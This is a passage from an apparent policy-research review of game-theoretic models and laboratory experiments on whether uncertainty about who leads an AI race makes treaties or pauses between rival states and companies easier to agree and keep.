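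Suppose γ is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.45. Countries that know γ will form a treaty of seven if it is 0.15 and three if it is 0.45, an average of five. Countries that know only the average γ, 0.3, will form a treaty of four. Uncertainty therefore makes the treaty smaller, as Kolstad found it generally does. If countries learn γ after joining but before acting, the only treaty that holds has three members, who cut only if γ is high. Kolstad found that a larger treaty may also hold when a high γ is unlikely.

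The number of members is a poor guide to how much good a treaty does. In a world of ten countries, those figures imply an expected net benefit of 8 with no learning, 7 with full learning and 5.25 with partial learning. The countries therefore do best if they never find out, even though their treaty would have more members on average if they knew from the start. Kolstad and Ulph similarly concluded that full or partial learning generally reduces the welfare that treaties can achieve.

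Finus and Pintassilgo get a different answer because their countries can adjust the size of their cuts, which makes information about the right size valuable. In the all-or-nothing model, information mainly changes who joins. A cap on computing power resembles the adjustable cuts because it could be set at any level, while a halt is closer to all-or-nothing.

### Paying the reluctant country

A side payment can achieve the same result as the veil. In the three-country example, the country with the least to gain needs 10.5 to stay. The country with the most to gain is 13.5 better off if it does, so it can pay that amount and still benefit. With the payment, all three sign even though they know their values, and the total is 54, the same as behind the veil.

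With more countries, knowing who gains can sometimes lead to a better outcome. Finus and Pintassilgo gave n countries values from 1 to n. Without payments between countries, knowing these values is harmful. When there are four or more countries, only the two with the highest values sign, whereas a treaty signed without knowing the values has three members. With payments, the informed countries can always form a treaty of at least three. The total benefit is still higher without this knowledge when there are four to nine countries, but it is higher with the knowledge when there are ten or more. The more the countries differ, the more they save by dividing the work efficiently, and members can use those savings to pay each other to stay.

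The no-learning case is an unrealistic standard for AI, because governments would probably learn a good deal between signing a treaty and carrying it out. Partial learning is more realistic, and in these results it never does better than full learning with side payments.

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, was also sceptical about the veil. Fujita allowed side payments and asked when every country would join. Three countries all join, whether they negotiate before or after learning their values. With four or more, the full treaty always fails behind the veil, because each country gains too much by letting the others do the work. If the countries know their values, the treaty can hold, as long as the values differ enough. For example, it holds when one of four countries has 60% of the total benefit and the others have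 20%, 10% and 10%, but fails when the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

Fujita concluded that the timing of negotiations makes no significant difference, and that a rule ending the treaty as soon as any country leaves matters more. With that rule, a treaty between any number of countries can hold, although they need side payments if they already know what each stands to gain. In a 2003 draft, Kolstad questions whether the threat to end the treaty is credible, since the remaining members would do better to continue without the country that left. But with only two countries, the treaty ends automatically if either leaves.

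In more realistic models, information also seems better than ignorance when payments are possible. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, used a climate model with large differences between regions. When they included transfers to discourage free-riding, their conclusions about learning were much more positive than those from the simpler models.

In his 2005 paper, Kolstad calls direct payments between governments politically difficult and points out that governments can disguise them as concessions on another subject. He cites a suggestion that Canada received a good deal on developing the Columbia River in return for better defence support to the United States. A follower in AI could likewise offer the leader a concession on trade or a territorial dispute.

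### What changes when the race has a winner

In the pollution models, a country that stays out of a treaty saves money and enjoys cleaner air but gains no power over the members. A country that stays out of an AI treaty might gain such power, and the two-country model can be extended to include this. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any of these papers.

Suppose both countries have a value of 2, so that each gets 8 from cooperating and 6 from acting alone. Suppose also that if they do not cooperate, the winner takes 5 from the loser. At even odds, this does not change a risk-neutral government's decision, because it is as likely to gain the 5 as to lose it, and both countries still sign. A government with an 80% chance of winning expects a net gain of 3 from this transfer. Acting alone is then worth 9 to it, so it refuses a treaty worth 8. It would refuse whenever its chance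 of winning was above 70%.

Uncertainty about who will win can therefore make limits easier to agree on, even when governments are neutral about risk, provided that the limits give both governments a benefit that racing would destroy. A larger prize lowers the chance of winning at which a government would refuse the treaty. If the winner took 20 instead of 5, a government would refuse if its chance of winning were above 55%.

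Side payments can make this treaty acceptable to both countries too. At odds of 80–20, the leader needs only 1 more to sign, and the follower, which values the race at 3, gains 5 from the treaty. Cooperation makes the two countries 4 better off in total whatever the odds, whereas in Moorhouse's model the surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead. In this model, a clear lead therefore rules out equal terms but not every agreement. The follower can also pay in instalments and stop if the leader breaks the limits, so the deal does not depend on a winner's promise. But if the leader's chance of winning kept rising, it would require a larger payment, and if it suddenly gained a decisive lead, it would no longer need the treaty.

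A race for AI also differs from an ordinary pollution problem because the race itself may raise the chance of disaster, which could make agreement easier. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, studied countries whose own conduct affects the risk of a sudden increase in environmental damage. They found that this kind of uncertainty may increase participation in agreements, and that in their model full cooperation can last only under such uncertainty. Laboratory experiments on climate thresholds test how people behave when they face such a danger.

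Third countries would bring back the problem of free-riding. If the United States and China slowed down, others could enjoy the added safety and use the time to catch up. Finus and Pintassilgo note that large coalitions are hard to form when outsiders benefit from them, but easy to form when they harm outsiders. A treaty that reserved access to advanced chips for its members might therefore attract more countries than one that only imposed limits.

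Finus and Pintassilgo concluded that the veil is most likely to help when countries are less certain about who will gain than about how much there is to gain. For AI, governments would ideally know how dangerous the technology is but not who will lead. Richard Cooper's study of a century of public health agreements fits this view, though Kolstad cites it as evidence against the veil. Cooper argued that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while it costs them something and they are unsure of the benefits.

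Governments may find it hard to learn how dangerous AI systems are without also learning which country is ahead. When a company tests a new AI system and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks, the result shows both how dangerous such systems are and which country built one first.

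## Technology race models and the danger of a close contest

In Moorhouse's model, the surplus from a deal is largest when each side has an even chance of winning. But evenly matched rivals may also be the most willing to take risks to get ahead. Economists and political scientists have built several models of how states or companies race for a dangerous technology when no agreement restrains them. In most of these models, the danger is greatest when the rivals are close.

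### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team decides how much care to take. The team that is still ahead after the delay from its precautions wins, and the less care it has taken, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

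Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, restated the solution for two rivals that know each other's capability. Let one unit of capability be the cost of taking every possible precaution, and let Δ be the leader's head start in those units. Let η be the enmity between the rivals, which runs from just above 0, when neither much minds losing, to 1, when each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The probability that the leader avoids a disaster is then

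Δ/η, or 1 if Δ is larger than η

With a head start of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (η = 1), the leader avoids disaster with a probability of only 30%. Against a milder rival (η = 0.5), the probability is 60%. If the two rivals are exactly level, disaster is certain. A leader can use its head start to take precautions and still finish first, but a bitter enemy will overtake it if it takes more precautions than the head start allows. A milder rival takes some precautions itself, which lets the leader take more.

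*Racing to the precipice* also shows that the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, information about the other teams.

In this model, the team that performs best always wins, however small its margin, so a close race does not have an uncertain outcome. The result looks discouraging for anyone who hopes that a close race will help agreement, but it does not show whether uncertainty about the outcome is dangerous. Testing that would require adding chance to the model.

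### How much luck decides

Emery-Xu and colleagues added it. In their model, two states compete for a military technology, and each one's performance is its capability minus what it spends on safety. Better performance makes winning more likely without guaranteeing it. If k₁ and k₂ are the two performance levels, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Economists call this a contest function. The number m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small advantage in performance matters. An advantage of half a unit gives a 73% chance of winning when m is 2, 88% when it is 4, and more than 99% when it is 10. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by its rival is worth 1 − η.

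The table applies these equations to bitter enemies that know each other's capability. The figures are worked out from the model and do not appear in the paper.

| Decisiveness (m) | Risk of disaster if the rivals are level | Risk of disaster if one is a full unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |

In all three rows, evenly matched rivals have an equal chance of winning. They take every precaution when luck matters a great deal, because cutting corners would hardly improve their chances, and almost none when luck matters little. Even odds are therefore dangerous only when rivals believe that a little less caution will decide the race.

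The first row also shows that a large lead is not always safer. A state that is well behind has little chance of winning unless it skimps on safety, and if it does win, everyone faces the risks of a badly tested system.

Two governments can therefore be unsure who will win either because they are level in a race where the next step is obvious or because nobody knows which line of research will succeed. Moorhouse's model treats these situations alike because only the odds of winning matter in it. If the governments race without a deal, however, the first situation is far more dangerous.

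Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races tend to become more decisive as a technology matures, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long its bombs would take. It spent heavily to build them faster, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some of his colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry anyway.

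If AI follows the same course, rivals should find restraint easier early, while they are still unsure what works. But nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest treating confident talk of rapid progress as a sign that governments believe the race is decisive. By that measure, it has probably become more decisive since they wrote.

### What the rivals know about each other

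The same model compares three levels of knowledge. With no information, a state knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. With private information, it knows only its own, and with public information it knows both.

Suppose two states are bitter enemies, each state's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and luck plays no part. Under the model's formulas, the risk of disaster is then zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

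With no information, each state is as likely to be ahead as behind, and neither wants to take risks that could spoil a victory it might win anyway. This is the closest any race model comes to a veil of ignorance, and it makes the race safer without a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race with no information is always at least as safe as one with private information. But they regard no information as a lower limit on what real states know, since a government usually has some idea of whether its own programme works.

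The benefit also depends on the assumption, used so far, that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If the loser's precautions matter just as much, because both sides test dangerous systems during the race, the risk with no information rises from zero to 50% in the same example. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

With private information, states that know they are weak cut back on safety, while states that know they are strong can be more careful. Public information can raise or lower the risk. If the rivals learn that they are far apart, the leader is under less pressure and the laggard has less to gain by taking risks. If they learn that they are close, both cut back sharply on safety. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, m. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than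 private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

Their historical cases are less convincing than the mathematics. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about the number of long-range missiles his country was making. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles to its own 40. The initial build-up fits the prediction that a state that thinks it is behind will take risks. But after learning it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, although the model predicts that it would slow down.

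The model does not include negotiation, so its results show the danger the states would face without an agreement, but not whether they would sign one.

### When a pause is in each state's interest

Roussel and colleagues use a similar contest function in their model of a halt. A state that races gains an extra 0.15 units of capability but accepts the 15% risk of catastrophe. Three variables matter besides the gap in capability. The first is the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. The second is the harm from a catastrophe, C, where 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The third is technological uncertainty, σ.

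These variables produce what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. In Safe Harmony, pausing is the only stable choice for both states. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would, but otherwise both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

The table shows how bad a catastrophe has to be for each world to appear, using their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1.

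| Gap | Preemption | In between | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.13 | C below 3.1 | Trust, 3.1 to 3.2 | C above 3.2 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Subversion, 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | None | Subversion, up to 3.9 | C above 3.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe preemption as dominant near parity. In the table, the range is widest close to parity but not at it, when the gap is about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. A laggard that close can overtake a leader that pauses, so the leader will not pause. States that are exactly level can settle on a pause when the harm is as low as 1.6, but each has to trust the other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, has a similar result. When rivals are highly hostile, a laggard close behind the leader is willing to cut corners, and the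 shared risk falls if it catches up.

Technological uncertainty makes a pause easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, level rivals can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8, and Safe Harmony begins at 2.2 instead of 8.9. The chance of winning by racing against a level rival that pauses falls from 82% to 68%, so there is less reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always wins, and σ is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness. The two models therefore agree partly because they share an equation, and their results should not count as two separate findings. The moratorium model does not include uncertainty about who is ahead, though Roussel and colleagues expect that it would also make a pause easier.

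In the earlier bargaining and treaty models, the leader is the reluctant party, but in the moratorium model it is usually the laggard, because the leader keeps its head start during a pause and will probably still win. A leader with a gap of 0.3 pauses whatever its rival does. So a lead's effect on willingness to sign depends on whether the limit would preserve that lead. If the United States were ahead, a rule that slowed both countries equally would suit it and give China more reason to refuse. A halt that gave China time to catch up would have the opposite effect.

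### Hidden progress

In the models so far, each rival makes a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time in response to each other. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In one model of a technology race between two companies, each company's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research does.

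Suppose a unit of progress raises a company's profits at rate 2 and lowers its rival's at rate 1, and a company doing safety research advances at half the top speed. Racing instead of pacing then adds 0.5 to each company's profit growth if both race, and 1 to a company's profit growth if it races alone. If the disaster rate from racing is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither company would gain by changing on its own). Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

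In this model, rivals can restrain each other when they are level. If one starts ahead, joint restraint requires the leader to slow down until the follower catches up, after which they advance together. The leader will do this only if it is not already too far ahead of safety research.

Secrecy makes this harder. If a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system, it can race and build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is therefore possible only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough. In the example above, where the disaster rate is constant outside the safe zone, raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 lets the companies tolerate a delay about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay.

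Openness helps here because companies can enforce a promise of restraint if they can see when a rival starts to speed up. By contrast, public information made the race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model more dangerous, since a company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry if nothing restrains either side. An inspector would probably report both how close the rivals are and whether either has sped up. Governments that agreed to inspections without agreeing to any limits might therefore make the race worse.

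Openness can also backfire among companies that want to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each company suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make stopping harder, because each company would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. It helps only when detection is fast enough.

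### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might instead offer the laggard something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a deal in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

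Stafford and Trager describe a "Goldilocks effect," in which a deal for the leader to share technology can fail if the gap between the two sides is too small or too large. In one of their examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. Both sides keep the deal when the gap is two discoveries. When it is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it expects to win anyway.

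The leader and the laggard do not always reach a deal. If ordinary AI advances bring little profit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up. If they bring too much, the two reach no deal, whatever the gap between them. Cooperation may also require high stakes. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing the race to a quarter in the same example, the deal failed at every gap because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

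A leader can get a laggard to stop racing by sharing technology when money would not work. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the payments end. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing. For some parameter values, the deal holds even when one side cannot check whether the other is complying.

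Stafford and Trager find a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries capable of building a bomb objected, and the treaty they were offered in 1968 also promised help with peaceful nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that at least one historian rejects this reading. The case also differs from the model because the nuclear powers had already won the race to the bomb, whereas the laggard in the model gives up a race that is still open.

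In this agreement, both sides know who is ahead, only the laggard accepts a limit, and the leader goes on to build transformative AI by itself. These features fit negotiating from strength, not the veil argument. But the leader bargains only because it might still lose, so a lead large enough to guarantee victory could end the deal too. The terms also look hard for the United States and China to accept, since China would have to settle for permanent second place in return for technology that was already out of date.

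### Whether uncertainty is itself the danger

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also challenges the veil argument. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states do not know what their rivals can do or intend to do. They assume the worst, arm themselves, and may decide to strike before they fall behind. She would rather get through this period quickly and openly than prolong it. She hopes that AGI itself could help governments predict how a rival will interpret their actions.

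Her historical example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Cuban crisis came a year after the United States learned that it was far ahead in long-range missiles. Better information about weapons did not prevent the worst crisis of the period, though uncertainty about intentions may have remained.

The race models support part of her argument. States with private information take risks when they fear they are behind, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. But these effects come from uncertainty about who is ahead, and they do not show that governments would be better off knowing who would win. Her argument also gives stronger reasons to oppose secrecy than to favour speed.

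In the same collection, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes the best case against speed. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Their published safety reports describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. He concedes that better safety procedures explain some of the change. In 2025, he also described policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under which each might relax its safeguards if others did.

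Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies would be able to observe one another's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power, but a fast race gives them reasons to hide their progress. She admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not. If openness needs an agreement, racing faster leaves less time to negotiate one. Even if the race became more open, governments might learn that they were almost level in a decisive race, which is the most dangerous thing they could learn in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

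### The value of a deal and the temptation to break it

The veil argument is about how much rivals would gain from a deal, while the race models are mostly about how much each would gain by pressing ahead. Parity can raise both gains. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not compare the two, but their equations can be used to do so.

In a race with a decisiveness of 10 between two evenly matched states that are bitter enemies, the risk of disaster without an agreement is 80%, and each state's expected payoff is 0.1, where 1 is the value of a safe victory. If both promise to take every precaution and do so, the risk disappears and each can expect 0.5. But if one state secretly takes about a fifth less care than it promised, it can expect 0.7.

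Now suppose that one state is a full unit ahead. The risk without an agreement is only 18%, so the states have much less to gain from one. Cheating is also less tempting than it was between equals, since the leader has almost no reason to do it and the laggard could gain only about 0.03 by cheating. But the laggard would be almost certain to lose if both took every precaution, so it would refuse equal terms and sign only in return for some payment.

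When luck matters more, evenly matched rivals have less reason to cheat on an agreement. If decisiveness falls from 10 to 4, an agreement still raises each state's payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, and cheating would raise it only to about 0.55. The extra gain from cheating falls from half of the gain from the agreement to a fifth. The best time to agree on limits would therefore be when rivals are close and nobody knows which approach will work. In 2026, experimenters put people in a similar race to see whether they behave as such models predict.

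Lower stakes also reduce the value of a deal and the temptation to break it. In the same collection as Kreps, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival. If he is right, insurance against losing would be worth less, but a state would also gain less by racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the harm at which evenly matched rivals can agree to pause, from 1.6 to 0.8.

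If the gap between the United States and China narrows, both governments may have more to gain from limits, but also from secretly breaking them. They might be more willing to sign an agreement, but they would need inspectors who could catch a violation before it decided the race.

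## Laboratory experiments on cooperation under uncertainty

The bargaining, treaty and race models all assume that people work out what they stand to gain and act on it. Experimenters can check whether people do this, and can randomly assign who knows their position. A direct test of the veil argument would have some pairs negotiate limits before a race, and others once one side was clearly ahead. The closest experiments each leave out part of this design. Some include an agreement but no race, and in the most relevant experiment on an AI race, players have no way to make an agreement.

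### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report 98 experiments based on the thought experiments of Rawls and Harsanyi. Students in Canada, the United States and Poland met in groups of five to choose a rule for distributing income. In most of the experiments, the organisers then placed each student at random in one of five income classes and paid them accordingly.

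The students could choose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls expected, or the average income, as Harsanyi expected. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income or capping the gap between richest and poorest, or they could propose their own rule. If a group failed to agree, the organisers picked a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous decision, 76 reached one. All seven groups that failed were in Warsaw, where the organisers called a vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. Roughly three-quarters of the groups that made a choice chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose Rawls's rule.

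The popular rule resembles the more modest deal in Moorhouse's model, in which the winner of the AI race keeps most of the resources but guarantees the loser a tenth. Governments that reasoned as these students did might find such a deal easier to accept than an even split.

But all these groups chose from behind a veil, so their high rate of agreement does not show that the veil caused it. Five students who knew their incomes might also have agreed, because they would have had time to talk (discussions averaged 25 minutes) and no national interests to defend.

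In some of the experiments, the students then earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the organisers taxed the higher earners to pay for the guaranteed minimum. After three rounds, the taxpayers were no less satisfied with the rule than the recipients. Recipients in groups that had chosen their own rule also worked harder over time, correcting 3.7 mistakes in the first round and 5.4 in the last, while recipients in groups that had the rule imposed on them did not improve.

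This is encouraging for anyone who worries that the winner will resent an early deal. However, the organisers collected the tax, so a student who disliked the rule could not refuse to pay, whereas the winner of an AI race could probably refuse to honour the deal.

### What changes when people know who they are

Another experiment compared people who knew which side was theirs with people who did not. The researchers asked 332 American students at Carnegie Mellon University and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University in Beijing to divide the cost of an environmental problem fairly between two parties. One party was richer, and the other was poorer but growing faster.

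The American and Chinese students had almost the same idea of a fair split when they didn't know which country was their own. Some of the students read about climate change, with the United States and China as the parties. On average, the Americans thought China should pay 41.7% of the cost, while the Chinese students thought it should pay 26.3%. Others read a disguised version of the problem about "Country A" and "Country B". In that version, the Americans thought the poorer country should pay 33.9% of the cost, and the Chinese students thought it should pay 33.6%.

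The students in this experiment did not negotiate, and they received a fixed fee whatever they answered, so the experiment measured opinions about fairness rather than willingness to sign an agreement. Governments also always know which country they represent, but this matters less if a deal's terms depend on an uncertain outcome. Under the rule "whoever wins gives the loser a tenth", the countries might as well be called A and B until the outcome is clearer, because neither government knows whether it will give or receive. A cap on advanced chips is harder to word this way, because both governments already know who has more of them.

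Knowing their rank can also lead people to reject an agreement from which nobody would lose. In an experiment on inequality, people chose between two projects, one of which paid everyone at least as much as the other but distributed the money less equally. Everyone chose the less equal project when they did not know what rank they would hold, and about 75% did once they knew. The rest chose the more equal project, which paid some people less and nobody more.

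That is clearer evidence for the veil argument, because the same choice became more contentious once people knew their positions. Even so, three-quarters of those who knew their positions accepted the better but less equal project. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that most governments that had fallen behind would refuse a treaty because the leader would gain more from it.

### Keeping the agreement afterwards

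An agreement made under uncertainty is of little use if people ignore it as soon as the uncertainty is resolved. *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements* (Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo, 2021) describes an experiment by Wolf and Dron (2020) in which this seems to have happened. Five players took money in turn from a shared pot. The first could take everything, and the fifth received whatever was left. Some groups first discussed how to share the pot and agreed on a rule before they knew the order of play.

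Groups that had made an agreement divided the money no more fairly than groups that could not communicate, because the players in the best positions still used their advantage. The player who goes first poses the same commitment problem as the winner of an AI race.

Klaser and colleagues object that the experiment does not test Rawls's theory properly, because each player stood for a generation, whereas Rawls meant an agreement among members of one generation about what to leave to later ones. In their own version, each generation had three players. They found that the veil was very effective at getting people to agree on a sustainable rule, but even small incentives to cheat could make them abandon the rule.

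Wolf and Dron's version is the better comparison for a treaty between the United States and China, since the eventual winner and loser would both negotiate it. Other experimenters have found that people are more willing to keep agreements made behind a veil of ignorance, especially when they later play with the same people they made the agreement with. That condition would hold for the two governments. But their temptation to break the agreement would be far greater than in any laboratory, where small temptations were enough to cause trouble.

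### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Experiments on climate thresholds test a different kind of uncertainty, one that makes cooperation harder. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had 400 students in Germany play in groups of ten. Each group had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated catastrophe that would cost every member money. When the students knew how much was enough, most groups avoided the catastrophe. They also cooperated when unsure how much the catastrophe would cost them. When they knew only that the required amount lay in a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

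A simpler example with invented figures shows why. Suppose ten players will each lose €20 unless together they pay in €100. If the other nine pay €10 each, the tenth does better to pay €10 too, because that saves €20. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anything between €50 and €150. Around the middle of that range, an extra euro reduces the risk of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who pays, so each player does better to keep the euro.

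Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the catastrophe would cost each player either €10 or €30, with equal probability, a risk-neutral player still expects to save €20 by paying €10.

In a later experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. When it was narrow enough, groups often cooperated again. Better science could therefore help an agreement even if some uncertainty remained.

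Governments trying to limit AI would face the harder version of this problem, because nobody knows how much computing power, or what level of ability, would make a system uncontrollable. They could agree that the danger was real and still do too little, because each might think that making its own system slightly larger would hardly change the risk. The problem should be less severe between two powers than among ten players, since each power would bear about half of the damage it caused, rather than a tenth.

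Finus and Pintassilgo concluded that countries negotiating a treaty should ideally be unsure who will gain but know how much there is to gain. The threshold experiments also narrow this conclusion, because people in them coped well with not knowing how bad a disaster would be but needed a good idea of how to avoid it.

### An AI race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports the results of a game in which pairs of people played rival technology companies. The experimenters recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished.

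In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

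A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had never chosen Safe.

| Maximum risk | Players in the analysis | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they did not. The 10% group, which the experimenters added later, played somewhat less safely than the other two. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages do not support it.)

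The rules help explain why such a high risk had so little effect. If a rival chose Safe in all nine rounds, a player who did the same would tie and earn 59 units. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who instead chose Unsafe just once would win and could expect about 99 units, because one Unsafe choice in nine carried a risk of only 10%. In the theoretical models, the same temptation makes a race between near-equals dangerous.

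The players' attitudes to risk also did not predict how safely they played. Before the race, each had picked one of six options, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a gamble that would pay either 2 or 70 units. This is a slight reason to doubt Moorhouse's insurance argument, which relies on governments disliking risk. But 70 units was only £1.40, and people who gamble with such small sums may still want insurance against losing everything.

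### How players behaved when they fell behind

The finding in the title is weaker than it sounds. The experimenters looked at race position only after their planned predictions had failed, and its effect depended on what happened in the previous round. If both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result only just reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice.

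Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those in front were more likely to choose it again. When the analysis ignored these differences, position had no clear effect. An effect of position may be hard to detect because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in front include many who were inclined to take risks from the start.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the rival had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns do not establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

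Part of the effect of falling behind may also come from the experiment's rules. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned more in every round. In a real race, a disaster could harm the laggard too, although in the race models the laggard often takes more risk than the leader even when a disaster would harm both sides.

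The experiment suggests that a follower asked to accept limits would probably want something in return, as in Stafford and Trager's model, because a limit that froze the gap would remove the main attraction of Unsafe play for someone who is behind. It also suggests that the leader's own conduct may matter a great deal. If people respond mainly to what their rival has just done, a leader that visibly slows down first has a better chance of getting the follower to slow down too than one that demands restraint while racing ahead.

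These results give little support to negotiating from strength, but they do not refute it, because that doctrine is about followers who see that they cannot win. In this game, an Unsafe choice gained only half a step on a rival who played Safe, so few players can have been hopelessly behind, and none of them had anyone to make concessions to. The game also does not test the veil argument, because both players always knew exactly who was ahead and the experimenters did not vary how uncertain the outcome was.

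### How far players can stand in for governments

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or online workers, and they played for small sums. In the AI race experiment, the session took about 20 minutes and the bonus was capped at £5. About 44% of the players in the analysis came from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Governments, by contrast, have expert advisers and months to deliberate. They also answer to voters, generals or party officials, who may punish a concession that a student could make freely.

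Professionals seem to resemble students in one respect. A worldwide survey of people involved in climate policy found that they saw most of the major parties using the principles of fairness that suited each party's own interests, which is consistent with what the American and Chinese students did when they knew which country was theirs. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results were similar in all three countries, including Poland, which had a communist government at the time, so the preference for a guaranteed minimum does not seem to be peculiar to one political culture.

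Carrying over the size of an effect from the laboratory to governments is much less safe. A veil that raises agreement from 75% to 100% among strangers choosing between two projects might do nothing for two governments that have distrusted each other for decades. It might also do far more if they believed the loser would lose everything, a fear that no experimenter can ethically or affordably create.

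Role-playing exercises give up experimental control to get closer to real politics. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies during an imagined AI race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. It describes international agreements as a recurring feature of play, along with doubts about whether they would hold. But the study relied on the organisers' observations and did not assign leads at random, so it cannot show whether players agreed more readily while it was still unclear who would lead.

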